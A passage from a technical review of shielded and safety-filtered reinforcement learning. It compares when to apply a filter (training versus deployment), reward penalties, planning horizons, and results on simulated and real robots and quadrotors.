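Three methods without a shield, which only discouraged violations during training, had negative returns on all eight dynamic tasks. Their policies learned from harsh penalties to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. On the harder static obstacle task, two of them outscored DMPS, with returns of 33 and 34 against 20, but they averaged 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode.

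Banerjee and colleagues also varied the horizon on the task with two thick walls and a robot that accelerates in any direction. Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five. Planning nine steps ahead sped up learning but gave the same final performance as five.

### Planning time and the model

Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per intervention, or about 10 seconds per episode at 24 interventions. A simulator can pause during planning, but a real robot would have to follow its backup policy until the planner finished, which would bring back some of the behaviour that DMPS is meant to avoid. Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python on one processor core and expect faster code to cut this time substantially. However, the number of expansions needed grew roughly exponentially with search depth.

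DMPS also requires an exact, deterministic model to simulate the backup policy and to plan. Banerjee and colleagues expect that the extensions of MPS to random disturbances would also work for DMPS, but they did not test this.

Later planners combine the search and the shield in other ways. In *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025) gradually refine random trajectories, shielding every sample along the way. They report computing times under a second, including for a tractor with a trailer. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) adapts this method to a learned model of the environment, with stopping as the backup. It shields the candidates during the search and then the final plan, because averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one.

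A planner can also make performance worse when it misjudges the task. In *Back on Track* (2026), a planner with a learned model corrected a robot's policy when the policy seemed to be making no progress, such as when it opened the wrong drawer. The planner rescued 369 attempts that would have failed but spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. This system aims at task success, not safety. DMPS would still be safe after a similar mistake, but it might perform the task less well.

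### What the learner records

A designer who trains the policy with the shield on must decide which action to record when the shield rejects the policy's proposal. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), the choice depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from its current policy's actions, so it must store the proposed action with the result of the executed one. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from other controllers' actions, so it can store the executed action instead.

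Suppose the car is at (12, 5) and the learned policy proposes to accelerate by 1. MPS instead brakes by 2, and the car moves to (7, 3). An on-policy algorithm records that accelerating led to (7, 3). It would have recorded the same next state if the policy had proposed holding the speed or braking by 2, so these outcomes don't train the policy to prefer braking, which is safe, over the two unsafe proposals.

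A penalty for refused actions gives the learned policy an incentive to avoid them. DMPS records the refused action with a large negative reward and the executed action with the reward it earned. The policy can then learn the planner's manoeuvres, and it needs the planner less often. Wabersich and Zeilinger's penalty for interventions had a similar effect on their quadrotor.

### Whether a shield limits what the policy can learn

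Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training with a *perfect filter* costs nothing in the long run. Such a filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the viability kernel. The argument compares two sets of policies:

- A policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns as much with the filter as without it.
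- Any other policy becomes safe when combined with the filter, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

The best return under the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy. If the learning algorithm approaches the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together approach the best safe return. The theorem also requires the same filter in deployment as in training.

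A filter with a smaller recoverable set can exclude the best safe policy. Even with a perfect filter, the theorem does not cover how long learning takes. With the rotating walls, the MPS agent failed to find a good policy even though the shield permitted one.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in two tasks, with five seeds each. One filter was a form of MPS, with a trained fallback policy and stopping as the terminal condition. It had no violations during training, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety without a simulation, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

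In the task that rewarded driving fast round a circle inside a square wall, training with the MPS-like filter was faster and ended with a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting experience on crashes. The reward lay inside the wall, so stopping the car at the wall kept it near the reward, whereas the same kind of intervention at the rotating walls kept the robot away from the reward.

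### Filtering and penalties on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the training choices directly. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted positions, so a perfect flight was impossible. They used a predictive safety filter and trained each version with five seeds. The versions with a filter also began every episode from a state for which the filter could find a plan. The highest possible return was 250:

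| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

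The few violations under the filter occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened its constraints. All versions met the constraints when they flew with the filter after training.

Adding the filter only at deployment reduced the first policy's return from 222 to 200, because that policy was trained without corrections. Training with the filter recovered part of the loss, but a well-chosen penalty for violations recovered most of it without a filter. The remaining 4-point gap is small compared with the spread of about 14 across seeds and starting states.

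With a small correction penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter and could barely fly without it. A penalty of 10 removed most of this dependence with little loss of performance, while a penalty of 100 made the policy too cautious. Even the policies that flew well without the filter violated constraints, so a designer should not remove it after training.

The filter made each training step about five times slower. The version with all the changes reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training, so it still needed about twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a physical robot, where every step takes real time and a crash can break the machine.

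They then flew a real quadrotor with policies trained in a more detailed simulator, where the filter slowed training by only about 14%. Over five flights each, the average return, out of a maximum of 375, was 264 for the policy trained without a filter or penalty, 312 with a penalty for violations, and 316 for the best policy trained with the filter. Again, the filter improved final performance only slightly over a penalty, but it reduced violations in training from 14% of steps to 6%.

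### Later comparisons

The gain from training with a filter was larger in *FAITH*, whose learned filter corrects actions without simulating a fallback. On a circle-driving task, training the task policy without the filter reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0. On a simpler task, where the best possible return was −219.4, it reduced the return from −220.6 to −230.5. Safety also fell from 100% to about 98% on both tasks. These results come from three seeds. The filter also learned from different data in the two versions, so the policy's failure to adapt may not explain the whole loss. New policies trained with the finished filter did almost as well as the original ones, which suggests that designers can reuse a filter.

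*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a drifting car learned faster and earned higher average rewards when the filter was on during training. The filter's corrections were large at first and shrank as the policy improved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in both training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid triggering needless interventions. *SAFTER* (2026) differentiates through its filter, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action would affect the executed one.

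Another option is to explore in a learned model instead of the real system. Goodall and Belardinelli train the policy on trajectories sampled from their shield's dynamics model. The policy can then try dangerous actions without physical harm. But the shield keeps the real system out of some states, so the real system collects no data there and the model may be inaccurate.

### Adding the shield only at deployment

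Sometimes the policy already exists and retraining is impractical. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) adds a filter to robot policies trained on recorded demonstrations. In experiments on real robots, the policies succeeded in about 80% of attempts both with and without the filter.

This filter keeps the robot on the path its policy has planned, so the robot stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. A barrier-function filter pushed the robot away from danger, often into unfamiliar states from which the policy could not recover. The path-keeping filter had a 37% higher success rate in one comparison and a 51% higher rate across the simulations. For a policy that cannot adapt to its shield, a backup that slows the robot along its intended path may therefore reduce task success less than one that moves it off that path, provided that stopping on the path is safe.
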